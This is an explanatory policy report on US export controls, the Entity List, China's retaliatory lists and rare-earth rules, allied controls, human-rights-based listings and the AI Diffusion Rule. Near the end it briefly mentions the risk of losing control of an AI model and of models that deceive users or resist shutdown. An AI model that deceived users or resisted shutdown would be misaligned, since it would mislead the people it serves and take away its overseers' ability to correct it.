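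By contrast, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) concluded from a matched comparison in *Export controls and innovation performance* that listing stimulates innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found more patents and research spending among publicly traded firms between 2017 and 2022, especially those facing strong competition. Companies may apply for more patents partly to qualify for subsidies, so a higher count does not necessarily mean better technology. In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang found that controls hurt innovation in the short run but pushed firms to innovate in the long run, which could explain the conflicting results. However, their data, from 2010 to 2017, cover a period of much lighter restrictions, before BIS listed Huawei.

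Stronger evidence that controls can encourage research comes from a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials had dropped some products from the draft rule, so Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, could compare the controlled products with the dropped ones. Chinese firms that relied on the controlled products raised research spending by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. Restricting a product for many buyers may give Chinese suppliers a larger new market than listing one customer does, so the result may apply better to the wider chip ban than to the Entity List.

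### What American suppliers lost

Listing also hurts the companies that sell to the listed firm. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han et al., 2024), a study for the New York Fed, examined 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. The suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion altogether.

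The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, not an annual cost. The calculation adjusts for general market movements but not for other bad news about trade with China, which often came at the same time as a listing.

Crosignani and colleagues also compared suppliers' accounts with those of other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, and they did not find enough new customers elsewhere to replace the Chinese ones. To exclude listings that barely affected a supplier's business, the researchers left out 17 suppliers whose largest share-price fall did not come at their customer's first listing. The exclusion could also make the average loss look larger, but including the 17 gave similar, though less precise, results.

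The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, and they took on fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would resell the goods or be listed next. If listing one company also causes its unlisted competitors to lose some American suppliers, studies that compare listed and unlisted Chinese firms will understate the damage.

### Delay or faster substitution?

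Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced the American suppliers they lost with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. This count does not show whether the new suppliers were as good or as cheap.

Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that controls reduce American leverage by making China more independent. Once a Chinese company has paid to develop a substitute, it may not return to its American supplier even if the restrictions end. The threat of listing can also encourage unrestricted companies to switch to substitutes. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have shifted most visibly to domestic versions of older chips, partly in case future rules restrict those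 too.

Girishankar and Borman counter that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the recent controls. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, four years before BIS listed Huawei. They think the controls have given the United States time, because Chinese chips still lag behind and smuggled ones are expensive. On this view, Huawei would have built AI chips anyway and would have better ones today if TSMC still made them.

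The two arguments are compatible, because controls can hold a company back for several years and still leave it with stronger domestic suppliers. The delay is clear for Huawei, which took about five years to regain its revenue and now keeps less of it as profit. The case that listing sped up substitution is weaker, because most of Huawei's new AI customers came after the wider ban and Beijing's own policies had limited their choice.

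Some of the substitutes also come from other foreign suppliers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) studied country-wide US controls on particular products and found that they reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other producing countries rose by 66.2%, led by the European Union and Japan. The extra equipment helped Chinese factories make more chips. The factories may have been stockpiling before those countries tightened their own rules, so part of the increase may be temporary.

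Purchases by buyers who can choose freely would be better evidence of whether Huawei's chips are a real substitute for Nvidia's. They would be if Chinese companies could import as many H200s as they liked and still bought from Huawei. Beijing doesn't allow that choice in China, but sales in countries where Nvidia's chips are easily available could provide similar evidence. Data on how much of SMIC's advanced production uses Chinese tools would also help. If the share stays low, substitution has shifted China's dependence from foreign chips to the foreign machines used to make them.

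None of this would separate the effects of listing from those of the wider chip ban. To do that, researchers could compare listed companies with those that the End-User Review Committee approved for listing but BIS never added. Such companies would have raised similar concerns, so the comparison would avoid much of the selection problem. As of June 2026, the committee had approved DeepSeek for listing but BIS had not added it. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which is listed, both develop open-weight models under the same chip ban, and both have remained among China's leading developers. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and only the government could assemble a larger sample because the committee does not publish its votes.

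## How do trade bargaining, China's own lists and other governments' rules affect the controls?

The US government sometimes delays or withdraws export controls to protect trade talks with China, so an approved restriction may never take effect. China has its own lists and licensing rules, partly modelled on the American ones, which it also uses in bargaining. Other governments affect how well the controls work abroad, because companies in their countries may be able to replace American suppliers and their officials control the ports and warehouses that chips pass through.

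### The listings that BIS held back

In 2025 the End-User Review Committee approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List that BIS had still not added by June 2026, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter. They included DeepSeek and CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips. One of the sources said that at least 75 of the Chinese companies due for listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

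A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. According to Reuters' anonymous sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. The sources' explanation is consistent with the public record, since BIS added nobody to the list for more than eight months.

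The delay probably matters least for DeepSeek, which already needed a licence for advanced chips. It matters more for companies that suppliers have never heard of. Malay Mail mentions several that officials wanted to list for supplying Russian drones recovered in Poland, and dozens that they had identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Without a listing, an honest supplier may have no way to learn what such a customer does.

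BIS normally publishes a listing without warning, which gives the company little time to stockpile. But CXMT has known since June that it may be listed, and could use the time to stock up on any American tools and parts it can still lawfully buy.

China's foreign ministry did not confirm the report that Washington was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek. Its spokesperson, Lin Jian, repeated that the United States was overstretching national security and abusing the Entity List, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The article also quoted Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, who called the reported restraint "a positive signal" but said that listings had done little to slow China's technology. Both of Hu's points could be true, because a listing can be expensive for one company without slowing the country's technology overall.

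The seven companies that BIS listed in November 2026 are all in Southeast Asia, as the research firm Rhodium Group points out in *Recursive Self-Denial*. DeepSeek and CXMT were not among them. Rhodium adds that Megaspeed's listing stalled for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it, and went ahead only after the investigation became a public scandal. Choosing companies in Southeast Asia let BIS act against suspected diversion without listing a company based in China.

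### What restraint buys and what it costs

The argument for restraint is that American manufacturers depend on Chinese minerals. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into car motors, missiles and disk drives. In the truce of late 2025, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its new rare-earth controls. A supporter of such deals could say that leaving DeepSeek off a list does little harm while the wider chip ban applies, but a magnet shortage could close car plants within weeks.

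Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing" an important security tool. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole because companies reappear under new names and BIS has to keep adding them.

Bargaining can also encourage companies to wait. A company has to persuade the committee to remove it from the list only if BIS has published its listing. A company that expects the next summit to bring another postponement therefore has little reason to change its behaviour.

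The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 shows that a ban can force a company to change and that a president can bargain the ban away. The Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE after it broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then said he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business, and Commerce lifted the ban in July. ZTE still had to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

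More recent deals have involved AI chips directly. BIS withdrew its letters to suppliers of chip-design software in July 2025, after China had agreed to speed up rare-earth exports. Bessent called the restriction on Nvidia's H20 a "negotiating chip" when the government reversed it that month. The restriction's official aim had been to keep the chip out of Chinese supercomputers, and rare-earth shipments do nothing to achieve that. Allies that Washington asks to adopt similar controls may reasonably wonder whether it will trade those away too.

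Such deals also reward both governments for creating new restrictions. In the 2025 truce, each side gave up rules it had introduced only weeks earlier.

### China's lists

China's Ministry of Commerce keeps or can create three lists of foreign companies, which White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* distinguishes:

- The Unreliable Entity List works more like sanctions than like the US Entity List. It can bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there. China announced it in May 2019, two weeks after the United States listed Huawei.
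- The export control list is the closest equivalent to the US Entity List. It names foreign buyers to whom Chinese exporters may not supply dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The ministry put 16 American entities on it in April 2025, then suspended the measure for 90 days in May as part of an earlier tariff truce.
- The watch list resembles BIS's Unverified List and is for buyers who do not cooperate with checks on how they use Chinese goods. The ministry had not published one when White & Case wrote in October 2025.

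China added 14 foreign entities to the Unreliable Entity List in October 2025, according to Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025). One was TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor. Listing the firm may discourage the kind of research that exposed how Huawei got its chips.

China also restricts exports by user and use. In December 2024, a day after BIS listed 140 companies and tightened its rules on chipmaking tools, China's commerce ministry banned dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. The same notice generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and ammunition, to the United States. China later suspended the ban on the metals but kept the military ban. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* dates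 this first suspension from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026.

Buyers got around the metals ban much as Chinese companies get around American controls. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months from December 2024, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Some of this material probably came from China.

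### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

China issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. The notice required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for certain rare-earth goods, even when shipping them between two other countries. White & Case calls the notice's ownership provision a direct response to the American rule and says China had never before claimed such reach for its export controls.

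| Technique | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting content | Normally more than 25% controlled American content by value | At least 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value |
| Following technology | Foreign direct product rules | Rare-earth goods made abroad with controlled Chinese technology |
| Following the goods | Licences for reexports | Licences for Chinese rare earths moving between foreign countries |
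| Following ownership | The Affiliates Rule, at 50% | Refusal in principle for companies at least 50% owned by listed buyers |
| Judging the use | Controls on weapons, military uses and supercomputers | Refusal in principle for military uses, and case-by-case review for advanced chips and some AI research |
| Informing the next buyer | A voluntary supplier's certificate | A compulsory declaration of compliance |

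The Chinese notice set an extremely low content threshold. If a German company sold a $10,000 motor assembly to a robot maker in South Korea, the assembly would usually need more than $2,500 of controlled American content to be subject to the EAR. Under the Chinese notice, $10 worth of the specified rare earths in its magnets could be enough. However, the American threshold is zero for some chipmaking equipment, so China did not invent the practice of controlling a product because of a tiny component.

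The provisions on chips and AI were a warning to American allies as well as to the United States. The ministry would decide case by case whether rare earths could go to makers of logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, makers of memory chips with 256 or more layers, or their equipment suppliers. It would do the same for AI research "with potential military uses", a phrase that could cover almost any leading AI developer. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* cites a person familiar with the Dutch lithography company ASML, who said it was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments.

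In answers reposted by the metals-data company SMM, the ministry defended the notice by describing controls on dual-use rare earths as common internationally.

Nobody knows how well the ministry could have enforced the notice, because China suspended all of it in November 2025, before the parts on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December. The ministry would have had trouble tracing a few dollars' worth of dysprosium through several factories. But it could have punished a company it suspected by refusing its next licence, just as BIS can threaten a data centre with "future export restrictions".

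### How China responded to the November 2026 rule

The US rule on remote access gave China an early chance to use this leverage. On 17 November 2026, the day after the US announced the rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for US laws that apply abroad, though China's own rare-earth notice had claimed similar powers. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way".

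A week later, the commerce ministry instead extended a concession, suspending the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for another two months, until 27 January 2027. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this "continued goodwill and flexibility".

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing see divisions inside the US administration as a cause of the new rule, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. She says China needs to stop a spiral of further controls and should "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of his team.

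If she is right, the threat of new controls can draw China into talks as well as drive it away from them. The episode is some evidence against the view that any tightening will immediately lead China to cut off minerals to the United States. But China may only have postponed its response. The previous suspension of the metals ban lasted a year, and this one lasts two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension of the October 2025 measures now ends on 10 January 2027, the same day as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Beijing will therefore have two early chances to restore its controls, as each of its own suspensions ends.

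Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Ten days later, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the United States would tighten its chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Rhodium Group thinks Washington most likely won't commit to either strict controls or a deal, because it fears Chinese retaliation and influence within the White House keeps shifting.

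### What other governments add

American law covers many foreign goods, but BIS officers cannot search a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia, on their own authority. Other governments can search warehouses in their own territory, and they can restrict goods that are not subject to the EAR. Their laws differ from American ones in what a seller must know for a restriction to apply and in whether it matters that the buyer is named on a list.

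The European Union relies mainly on end-use controls. Its 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence for a good that is not on the EU's control list if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. The definition of military end use mostly covers goods that go into weapons or help to make them, so it misses ordinary goods that an army uses for something else. It is also unclear whether the EU's arms embargo on China, a political declaration from 1989, fits the regulation's definition of an embargo. National authorities issue the licences and may disagree about whether the military end-use control applies to China.

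Britain dealt with both problems in 2022 by adding China to its military end-use control and widening the control to cover goods for armed forces, police and security services. The wider control applies only when officials notify the exporter, much like BIS's "is informed" letters. A British exporter that receives no notice may not know that officials are worried about its customer.

A Japanese exporter needs a licence to supply an organisation on Japan's End User List unless it is clear that the goods will not help to make weapons of mass destruction. The exporter can therefore sell plainly harmless goods to a listed institute without a licence, whereas an entry on BIS's Entity List covering "all items subject to the EAR" would require one. Japan tightened its separate controls on goods for conventional weapons in October 2025. China's commerce ministry had already urged Japan to stop adding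 Chinese companies to the End User List.

Taiwan's list is closer to the American model. In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 entries, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers. Exporters need a permit to sell strategic high-tech goods to anyone on the list. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei five years earlier because of American rules, so the change probably mattered more to Taiwanese companies selling materials and equipment for chip factories. It also gave Taiwanese prosecutors a local law to enforce, whether or not the goods contained anything American.

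Malaysia and Singapore matter more as transit points for AI chips than as makers of them. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country, and traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This gives Malaysian officials legal grounds to stop shipments that were previously only a US concern. The rule does not apply to chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre, so it does not stop Chinese companies from renting them.

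Singapore relies on fraud law, which does not cover a dealer who openly buys servers for China from a seller who does not care where they go, because nobody has lied. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed when BIS listed the company. Singapore does not have to adopt BIS's reasons for the listing, and its prosecutors would still need to prove an offence under Singaporean law.

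### When a buyer can go elsewhere

A control by one country hurts its target only if the target cannot easily buy the same goods from another country. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker wants 1,000 machines a year and normally buys 600 from American companies and 400 from Japanese ones. The United States blocks all 600. If the Japanese companies can make 450 more, the chipmaker still gets 850, so American companies lose 600 sales while the chipmaker is only 150 machines short. If the Japanese companies cannot expand, the chipmaker gets only 400. If Japan adopts the same control, it gets none.

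The United States can close this gap by persuading the other supplier's government to impose similar controls, or by using a foreign direct product rule to cover that supplier's goods. Such a rule worked against Huawei because the other factories that could make its chips also depended on American equipment. It works less well if foreign toolmakers can replace their American parts, and each new rule gives them more reason to do so.

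China's strength in rare earths also comes from a shortage of alternatives. Opening new mines isn't enough, because companies outside China often lack the know-how to separate the metals and make magnets on a large scale. Even MP Materials, the leading American producer, had help from the Chinese company Shenghe Resources in developing its California mine, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. A specialist quoted there expects China to keep considerable influence until countries such as the United States have built their own supply chains, which will take time. Each time China uses its controls, investing in those supply chains becomes more attractive.

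Rhodium Group estimates how much depends on Chinese substitutes for American AI chips. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces its controls and withdraws permission for H200 sales.

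| US policy | American lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | American lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement would reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies by about 71% if Chinese chip output grows slowly (1 − 5 ÷ 17) and by 40% if it grows fast (1 − 3 ÷ 5). These forecasts assume that Washington can stop smuggling and unlicensed rentals, which it has not yet done. They also leave out the possibility that strict enforcement would speed up Chinese chip production.

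The answer may also depend on the kind of AI work. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) accept that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing power, but think demand for affordable AI services will speed up the move to Chinese chips. A company that only runs a finished model for its customers can spread the work over many slower chips, but a developer training a leading model needs thousands of fast chips that work together reliably and has fewer suppliers to choose from.

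## Have these tools been used for aims other than national security?

In 2019 the US government put eight Chinese technology companies on the Entity List for their part in repressing Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, without claiming that they threatened American security. Two years later it listed an Israeli spyware company because governments had used its product against journalists and activists. The European Union controls exports of surveillance tools on human-rights grounds, and nuclear suppliers generally sell reactors only to countries that accept inspections. All of these measures aim to prevent deliberate misuse rather than accidents, which are a large part of what people mean by AI safety.

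### Security and safety

A security objective is to deny a capability to a rival or hostile user, while a safety objective is to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, whoever develops it.

The two objectives overlap when the danger is misuse. If a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus or a foreign intelligence service attack a power grid, keeping the model away from them serves both objectives. The harms that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited for its November 2026 rule, including more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, are all forms of misuse.

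National security and AI safety call for different controls when nobody intends the harm. If a company in Paris and a company in Shanghai train similar models with the same precautions, the risk of losing control of a model is the same, but only the Shanghai company needs a US licence for its chips. To prevent accidents, officials would have to look at how each company tests and contains its models, and treat a careless company in an allied country more strictly than a careful one in a rival country. They would also need to cover American developers, which export controls mostly can't do, because a company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there exports nothing.

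### How much room "foreign policy" gives

The policy section of the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* gives two main grounds for restricting exports. One is that the goods would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US national security. The other is that the restriction is necessary "to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its declared international obligations. The section also lists more specific purposes, including protecting human rights and carrying out commitments under international agreements.

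The Act does not define foreign policy, so a president has wide discretion over what counts. A president could declare that preventing AI disasters abroad was an aim of American foreign policy, and courts would probably be reluctant to disagree. An international agreement on AI safety would strengthen the case, because the government could then say it was carrying out a commitment.

The Act also requires the government to consider the economic impact of a control and to restrict exports only as far as necessary. Congress wrote that the government should use unilateral controls only to protect specific American interests. The power to regulate what Americans do abroad, rather than what they ship, covers only certain subjects, such as nuclear explosives, missiles and foreign military, security or intelligence services, so it does not extend to helping an ordinary foreign company train a model.

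One clause allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the policy section, which would be very restrictive if courts read it literally. Those objectives include making it easier for NATO forces to work together, and a rule about surveillance cameras would do little to help with that. BIS clearly does not read the clause as requiring every control to serve every objective.

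The Entity List has a narrower legal basis than export controls in general. The Act's provision on listing foreign persons refers to only one paragraph of the policy section, which covers weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure but does not mention human rights. The textile group Esquel, which was listed over forced labour, relied on this gap when it tried and failed to have its listing suspended. However, the Act also lets the Commerce Department take other action necessary to carry out the Act's policies.

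A company listed over poor AI safety practices could make a similar argument, with a somewhat stronger case than Esquel's. The policy section lists human rights as a purpose but does not mention accidents. Even the part on critical infrastructure covers only activities "undertaken specifically" to disrupt it, which would exclude a model accidentally shutting down a power grid.

### The Xinjiang listings

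The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 Chinese entities that the bureau said were implicated in mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the voice-recognition company iFlytek, and three of China's leading facial-recognition developers, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

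BIS cited only U.S. foreign policy interests. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time BIS had used the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items subject to the EAR. The accusation concerned what the companies had sold to the police, rather than any American goods they had bought.

Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said the listings would ensure that American technology was "not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. The restrictions went much further, requiring the companies to have a licence for everything subject to the EAR, whatever its intended use, with a presumption of denial for nearly all of it. SenseTime, for example, would have needed a licence for a chip to analyse hospital scans. BIS reserved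 case-by-case review for a few kinds of goods, such as equipment for detecting explosives or protecting people against chemical agents.

The listings quickly damaged the companies' foreign relationships. WorldECR (2019), a trade journal on export controls, cited a Bloomberg report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime the day the listings took effect. Longer-term commercial results varied. Hikvision's revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024. SenseTime's fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, but Chinese cities were cutting their spending on surveillance at the time, and the wider chip ban had begun.

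Some of the companies also kept using American technology. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek had rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips and that SenseTime had bought restricted components through subsidiaries.

It is harder to tell whether the listings reduced repression. BIS listed five of Hikvision's Xinjiang subsidiaries in March 2023, and Hikvision reportedly ended their local surveillance contracts in late 2024. The United States wanted this kind of change, but it came five years after the first listing, when much of the surveillance system was already in place. Hikvision was also under other pressure, including an American ban on approving its new equipment for sale. The police bureaus had little reason to change, since they could buy cameras and software from Chinese suppliers.

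### NSO Group

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) put two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, under a presumption of denial. NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, a program that can secretly take over a phone. BIS said the two companies had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. It cited both national security and foreign policy as reasons for the listing.

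In the same notice, BIS listed a Russian company and a Singaporean one for trading in ways to break into computer systems, which it said threatened people and organisations worldwide. Lawfare noted that BIS seldom lists companies from friendly countries such as Israel and Singapore. For AI safety, the most useful lesson of the case is probably that BIS can list a company for its conduct even if the company's government is an American partner.

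BIS could restrict NSO's supply of American goods, software and technology but not its sales of Pegasus, because Israel decides which countries NSO may sell to. The listing still hurt the company, partly by frightening lenders and business partners. The credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded NSO later that month and warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the listing had significantly damaged NSO's finances, and that the Trump administration did not intend to seek its removal.

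NSO's spending to get off the list also suggests that the listing matters to it. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, counts at least $7.6 million in American lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024 and another $190,000 in 2025. American investors have taken over the company, and a former US ambassador to Israel has become its chairman. NSO says it now has a strong human-rights programme.

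Panagiotopoulos suggests that American ownership could make the listing redundant, because the list covers only foreign companies. A change of ownership alone would probably not be enough, since an Israeli company with an American parent is still foreign. Moving the business into a new American company might work better. The US government could then lose its leverage over NSO even if NSO's customers kept misusing Pegasus.

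There is good evidence that they have. Otto (2026), in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, reports that The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that Pegasus spyware had infected a device belonging to the rector of the University of Belgrade in 2026. The rector had publicly supported student protests against corruption, and the infection required no action from him. A Serbian digital-rights group said it was the country's second confirmed Pegasus infection of the year.

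The listing therefore weakened NSO without making its product unavailable. It may have prevented some Pegasus infections, but there is no way to count them. Its effect is also hard to separate from the effects of lawsuits by WhatsApp and Apple and a 2023 executive order restricting the US government's own use of commercial spyware.

### The EU's control on surveillance exports

The European Union controls the use of surveillance tools without naming buyers. Article 5 of its 2021 dual-use regulation covers tools that are not on the EU's control list. It is the fourth such "catch-all" in the regulation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The older three concern weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment.

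The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) set out two ways the control can apply:

- A national authority tells the exporter that the goods may be for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter then needs a licence.
- The exporter learns of such a purpose from its own checks. It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

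Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. It must make a reasonable effort to check, but knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. The American definition of knowledge is broader because it includes awareness that something is highly probable. A European company that thinks a police force will probably misuse its software, but has no firm evidence, may not have to report it.

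The control is also limited to goods whose main purpose is the covert surveillance of people. It does not cover an ordinary network of street cameras, but under the guidelines, a whole system of cameras and AI software could be covered. Some facial-recognition software could be covered too. A general-purpose language model probably would not be, even if a police force planned to search intercepted messages with it, because its developer did not design it mainly for covert surveillance.

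EU countries refuse few of these exports. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export surveillance items in 2024, along with 293 approvals and 13 refusals. About 4% of the decisions were refusals:

13 ÷ (293 + 13) ≈ 0.042

These figures are weak evidence about Article 5 because 233 of the 320 applications were for telecommunications interception systems, which are on the EU's control list and need a licence regardless of Article 5. A low refusal rate could mean that governments are lenient or that exporters don't apply when they expect a refusal. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* describes Human Rights Watch's complaint that the EU publishes the types of technology and the destination countries separately. Outsiders therefore cannot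 see which country bought which tool. The Commission is evaluating the whole regulation and has invited comments, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*.

In July 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed similar controls on facial-recognition systems for mass surveillance and on exports to foreign police and security services, but it had not finished the rules when the Biden administration left office.

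### Inspections as a condition of nuclear supply

Nuclear exporters have the longest experience of offering access in return for good conduct. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries, agreed to sell reactors, fuel and related equipment only to countries that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all nuclear material in the country, including material from other sources. The condition does not apply to countries that the main nuclear treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Before then, many suppliers required inspections only of what they had sold, so a country could run an inspected power station beside a secret weapons plant.

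Any country can meet this condition, and an international body checks whether it has. The condition probably had some influence even before it became general. Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspections in December 1991, after Germany, an important supplier to both, had announced that it would insist on them. But the two countries had also returned to civilian rule and were ending their nuclear rivalry, which may have mattered more.

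Iraq had accepted full inspections but was still able to run a secret weapons programme, because inspectors mainly visited the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA developed an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The suppliers have not made it a general condition of sale.

Nuclear suppliers have also made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for inspections at all nuclear facilities. India has nuclear weapons and allows inspections only at the facilities it designates as civilian. The exemption weakened other countries' incentive to accept full inspections, since India gained access to the nuclear market without them.

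Nuclear safeguards serve a security objective, despite their name. Inspectors check that nobody has taken material for weapons, not whether a reactor might melt down. The Nuclear Suppliers Group normally requires a buyer country to accept full inspections, but in exceptional cases it lets members sell without them if the goods are essential for running an existing plant safely. Russia used this exception in 2001 to justify supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station, over the objections of most other members.

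### Conditions for AI chips and model weights

BIS tried a similar approach with AI in September 2024, when it opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has checked in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence for each order. Data centres in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not apply. Applicants elsewhere had to give BIS information about their customers, suppliers and security, and accept visits from American officials. BIS does not appear to have approved any data centres before it replaced the programme four months later.

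The replacement was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Morrison Foerster describes as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely. Countries under an arms embargo remained largely shut out. Most other countries had a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s:

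790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Buyers could get more by meeting conditions. A data-centre company that met strict standards for computer security, physical security and staff vetting could apply for approval to exceed the allowance. A cloud company from the United States or a partner country could get a single approval for sites around the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any other country. A government could double its country's allowance by agreeing to align its policies with those of the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy, the last of which was the clearest sign of an aim beyond security.

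Developers also needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the partner countries. The requirement covered some models that foreign developers had trained on American chips. The aim was to stop rivals from stealing or buying the most capable models.

A government concerned mainly with accidents would have written the rule differently. The rule exempted openly released weights, however powerful the model, even though a developer cannot recall an open model after discovering a dangerous flaw. Its security standards addressed theft and diversion but did not require developers to test whether a model might deceive its users or resist shutdown. Good security does improve safety to some extent, because a thief may remove a stolen model's safeguards.

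The rule might have shown whether companies and governments would change their conduct to get chips, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that both industry and American allies had protested against it. The administration has since negotiated with some countries individually. It significantly relaxed controls on the United Arab Emirates in 2026, and *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return.

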